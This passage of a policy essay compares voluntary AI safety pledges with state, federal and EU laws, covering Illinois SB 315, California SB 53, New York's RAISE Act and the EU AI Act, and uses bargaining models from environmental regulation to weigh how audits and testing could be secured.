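An imperfect pledge can therefore be worth having even if several companies break it, as long as outsiders can tell which ones did. Anyone could check whether a company had met the Seoul deadline by looking for its policy. Outsiders mostly couldn't check the promise to hold back a model with intolerable risks, because the companies never set a verifiable limit.

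## How persuasion differs from legal compulsion

A law can set a limit that companies wouldn't choose for themselves, and it applies to companies that would never sign a pledge. But a law takes longer to write than a pledge, and legislators usually know less about AI models than the people who build them.

American developers now face outside audits through both persuasion and legal compulsion. The White House accord gives its six signatories until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

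### The same audit by two routes

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Six companies that chose to sign | Every developer that meets the law's definition |
| Who writes the standard | Each company | Legislators write the duty |
| How fast it can change | As soon as the signatories agree | When legislators pass an amendment |
| What the authority can inspect | What a company agrees to show | What the law or a court makes a company hand over |
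| What a breach costs | No set penalty | The state can enforce the law |
| Who can withdraw | Any signatory, at any time | No company, though Illinois could repeal the law and Congress could override it |

The accord doesn't apply to Microsoft or Amazon, whereas the Illinois law will apply to both if they are large enough. But a legal definition can miss a company that an official would have invited to join a voluntary agreement. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it probably falls outside the law.

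A legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor should check. If the standard is the company's own safety document, the audit can only be as strict as that document. METR's voluntary arrangement at Anthropic, which gives six evaluators nearly the same access as in-house staff, may well reveal more than an audit that a legislature could require of every developer.

The voluntary accord works much faster than Illinois's SB 315. Its signatories had three months to find an auditor, and only the accord could lead to an audit during 2027. Developers can also weaken voluntary standards just as fast. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in 2026, while Illinois legislators would have to vote in public to weaken SB 315.

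Laws can be hard to correct even when they work badly. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that requires reviews of projects' environmental effects. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, which has delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

If a company won't show its auditor a record, the auditor can complain or resign, but the accord doesn't let any official demand the record. A state that takes a company to court can ask the judge to order the company to disclose it. This may be the largest practical difference between the two audits, because a company with something to hide is the most likely to refuse.

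Dario Amodei worries most about companies withdrawing from their commitments. He welcomed the accord but argued that a single company going back on its promises is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A law can also be removed, but that releases every company at once. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. If Congress did this before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

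### How a voluntary practice becomes law

Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before the US government turned many of them into regulations. Wildeford considers this a common path. Some companies try a practice, governments ask others to copy it, and legislators eventually require it of the rest, by which time someone has shown that it is workable.

Frontier safety policies went from one company's idea to a legal requirement in a little over two years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic didn't ask for stricter laws sooner because, in 2023 and 2024, it wasn't clear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Laws requiring companies to disclose their procedures and incidents would supply the evidence for better rules later, so Anthropic supported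 SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315.

| Law | What it adds to a voluntary policy | What it leaves to the company | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, since January 2026 | A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | Its risk thresholds and safeguards | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and a state office that oversees developers | Much the same choices | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
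| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | A duty to assess and reduce severe risks, and a regulator that can test a model itself or restrict its sale | Most of the methods, and most of the testing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies this large. When Gallagher wrote about SB 53, Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion, so the company earned $1 million about every 26 minutes. At that revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million.

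SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule makes a published promise more believable to a rival deciding whether to match it, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove promises.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could rewrite and did rewrite in February.

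If a state fines companies only for breaking their own rules, a company is safest writing rules that are hard to break. Annual audits wouldn't solve this. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would pass the company. Similarly, thezvi doesn't see how a law could specify a mandatory risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

Legislators could require every framework to include certain thresholds and safeguards. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House, has argued that SB 53 is better without such requirements because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to know the best standard. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical details, but objects to leaving them to the companies that must comply.

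Accounting has an arrangement that avoids both. A nonprofit board of experts writes US accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called regulatory markets. The government would decide what safety results it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving and checking them. This would give the Illinois auditors something better to check than a company's own promises, but no such body exists yet.

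### Bargaining under the threat of a law

The threat of legislation can influence companies before any law passes. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a negotiation between a regulator and a polluting company. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose its own rule or do nothing, so each side compares the proposed deal with that uncertain outcome.

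Suppose a proposed law would require 30 days of outside testing before each release. A day of testing costs the developer $1 million if it arranges the testing itself, and $1.2 million under the law because of the extra paperwork, so complying would cost $36 million. If the developer thinks the law has a 50% chance of passing, refusing a deal has an expected cost of $18 million, and it would rather agree to up to 18 days of voluntary testing than refuse.

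Without a deal, a government that cares only about the number of days has a 50% chance of getting 30, so it expects 15 on average. Both sides therefore prefer any agreement between 15 and 18 days to no deal.

| Chance that the law passes | Fewest days the government would accept | Most days the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 15 | 18 |
| 90% | 27 | 32.4 |

If the chance of a law is 50%, skilful negotiation can win the government at most three more days of testing. Raising that chance from 20% to 50% wins it about nine. At 90%, the company would even accept slightly more testing than the law would require, because it saves on paperwork. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that a voluntary agreement could leave the environment better or worse protected, depending on how strong the threat of a law was and who had the bargaining power.

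The threat of federal legislation was weak when the six companies signed the accord. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump can still veto what they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Someone negotiating with a developer can honestly say that a federal law has become more likely, but not that one is about to pass.

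The example also involves only one company. If a deal with five developers is enough to make Congress lose interest, a sixth can refuse to join and still escape the law. The threat of a law works better against a group if the law would burden hold-outs most, for instance by exempting companies that already submit to outside testing.

### When self-regulation heads off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) points out that campaigning for a law is expensive for the people who want it. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing just enough of what the law would require that the rest isn't worth campaigning for.

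Suppose campaigners are certain to win a law requiring 30 days of testing if they try, but would give up ten of those days to avoid the effort. Winning is then worth 20 days to them after the effort is counted, so companies can stop them by volunteering 21. If a scandal makes people easier to organise, and campaigners would give up only two days to avoid the effort, companies have to volunteer 29.

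Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to cut pollution voluntarily. They used membership of conservation groups to measure that threat in the US, and found that companies cut their toxic emissions more where it was greater. They also showed that self-regulation can leave everyone better off under certain conditions, because campaigners get most of what they wanted and nobody pays for a political fight over regulation.

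This holds only if companies do what they volunteered to do. Campaigners make a poor trade if they give up on a law that would give testers 30 days, accept a promise of 21, and the testers then get only four. Because AI pledges have been hard to check, campaigners should probably ask for proof before they stop lobbying for a law.

There is little sign so far that AI developers' pledges have prevented legislation. California, New York and Illinois passed laws after the companies made pledges to the White House and in Seoul, and those pledges gave legislators text to work from. Congress has passed no equivalent law, but the president's opposition is a simpler explanation for that than the companies' pledges.

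### Between asking and ordering

A regulator can combine persuasion and punishment. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992) argued that it should begin with persuasion and increase the pressure only on companies that don't cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension, and licence revocation. If a company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most companies stay near the bottom because they know the regulator can escalate to the harsher penalties.

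If a developer withheld some test results from its auditor, such a regulator would first ask why. It would then send a formal warning, fine the developer, and eventually block its next release. The developer could end the process at any stage by handing over the results.

US federal officials can ask developers for safety measures, and in June 2026 they used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, but they have few options in between. A threat to pull a company's models because its audit was a month late would not be credible. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call actions like the one in June "presidential regulation" and consider them less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The European Commission has more options, since it can ask for documents, test a model, require changes, impose a fine or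 restrict sales.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the law then punishes the company for breaking them. SB 53 does not require the regulator's approval, so a company can satisfy it with a document with little substance.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested when self-regulation has real effects. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

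Segerson and Miceli's model seems to favor threats, which can get a company to sign, but companies that sign under an explicit threat may do less afterwards. It would be sensible to ask for a commitment before making any threat, provided that inspectors will visit later whether or not the company agrees. Short and Toffel's other result suggests that companies that have already missed a deadline, as several did after Seoul, should be put under a legal duty rather than asked for another pledge.

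The facilities in the study already had to obey a law, and a regulator could inspect them. US AI developers have neither a law nor a regulator of this kind at the federal level for severe risks, so the study is better evidence for adding inspection to voluntary commitments than for relying on the commitments alone.

Laws can also affect whether companies voluntarily do more than the minimum. If obeying an AI safety law protected developers from being sued, they would gain much less by doing more than it requires. In a November essay quoted by thezvi, Amodei argues that developers shouldn't get this protection. He also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas.

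### What each side wants

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for limits within hours of each other, though they asked for different things.

Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Axios reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. A public agency or government-licensed private organisations could run them. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with protections against political favouritism.

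According to InfoCom, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that risk assessments cover the training and internal use of models as well as their release, and that officials be able to block training if a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. The timing matters for audits too, because an auditor who sees a model only just before release would be too late to catch much of the danger that worries Amodei.

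OpenAI's proposal is less definite. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI presents these limits as shared industry standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

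To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next word, or piece of a word, is about as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it can miss abilities that a model gains later, when its developer trains it to use tools or carry out long tasks. Comparing companies would also require them all to use the same text. An auditor could check the measurements if the companies agreed on a method, or a regulator could impose one.

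OpenAI also gave a reason for wanting common rules that would matter to a developer willing to adopt safety practices only if its rivals do. It said it had paused some training and evaluation in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation." Neither statement commits the speaker to a particular rule. Similarly, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which national leaders published in September, asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" but doesn't specify who would make the testing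 mandatory.

The Trump administration prefers to let AI developers police themselves. Trump's adviser David Sacks told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up.

Sacks also called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would skew the rules in favour of the big labs. Besides start-ups, he worried about businesses that use small custom models, but Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most of these. It is less clear whether a business that adapts somebody else's large model would be exempt, because that depends on whether the law counts the computing power used to train the original. Safety advocates reply that some small models are dangerous because users can download them and remove the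 safeguards.

Others want to stop development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In November 2026, nonprofits sued to halt AI development. A court can order a company to stop without waiting for Congress or the president. But an order generally binds only the parties to the case, so rivals that weren't sued could continue. Judges also usually want evidence of a specific harm that has happened or is about to happen, which is hard to provide for a catastrophe that may never happen.

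### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) based its case for slowing down partly on a claim that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Sacks thinks the alarm is overblown. Evaluators with access to several companies' internal data could compare how fast AI is advancing with how fast work on safeguards is, and they might find that either Amodei or Sacks is wrong.

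The cost to small companies is also a factual question. Officials could estimate it from a draft law by counting the companies above the threshold and asking testers for quotes. The effect on competition with China is harder to estimate. Amodei thinks tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres would keep American companies far enough ahead to be careful. If China got around the controls, the same safety rules would do more harm to the US's competitive position.

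Better evidence wouldn't settle who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and also wants regulation. But he objects to letting the head of a company that is winning the race set the terms, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Even a sensible plan from Amodei wouldn't answer this objection. Someone who distrusts governments more than companies would draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, and could cite the export controls of June 2026 in support.

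People also differ on how much risk is worth taking for better medicine and faster growth. Altman said how much smarter than people AI should become is "a very deep question" for society. When safety standards are voluntary rather than set by law, a few companies decide such questions instead of legislators whom voters can remove.

The argument over a ban is about both facts and values. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei said yes, he and Casar would mostly disagree about whether China would really stop. If he said no, they would still have to argue about whether anyone can build superintelligence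 safely and whether the benefits justify trying.
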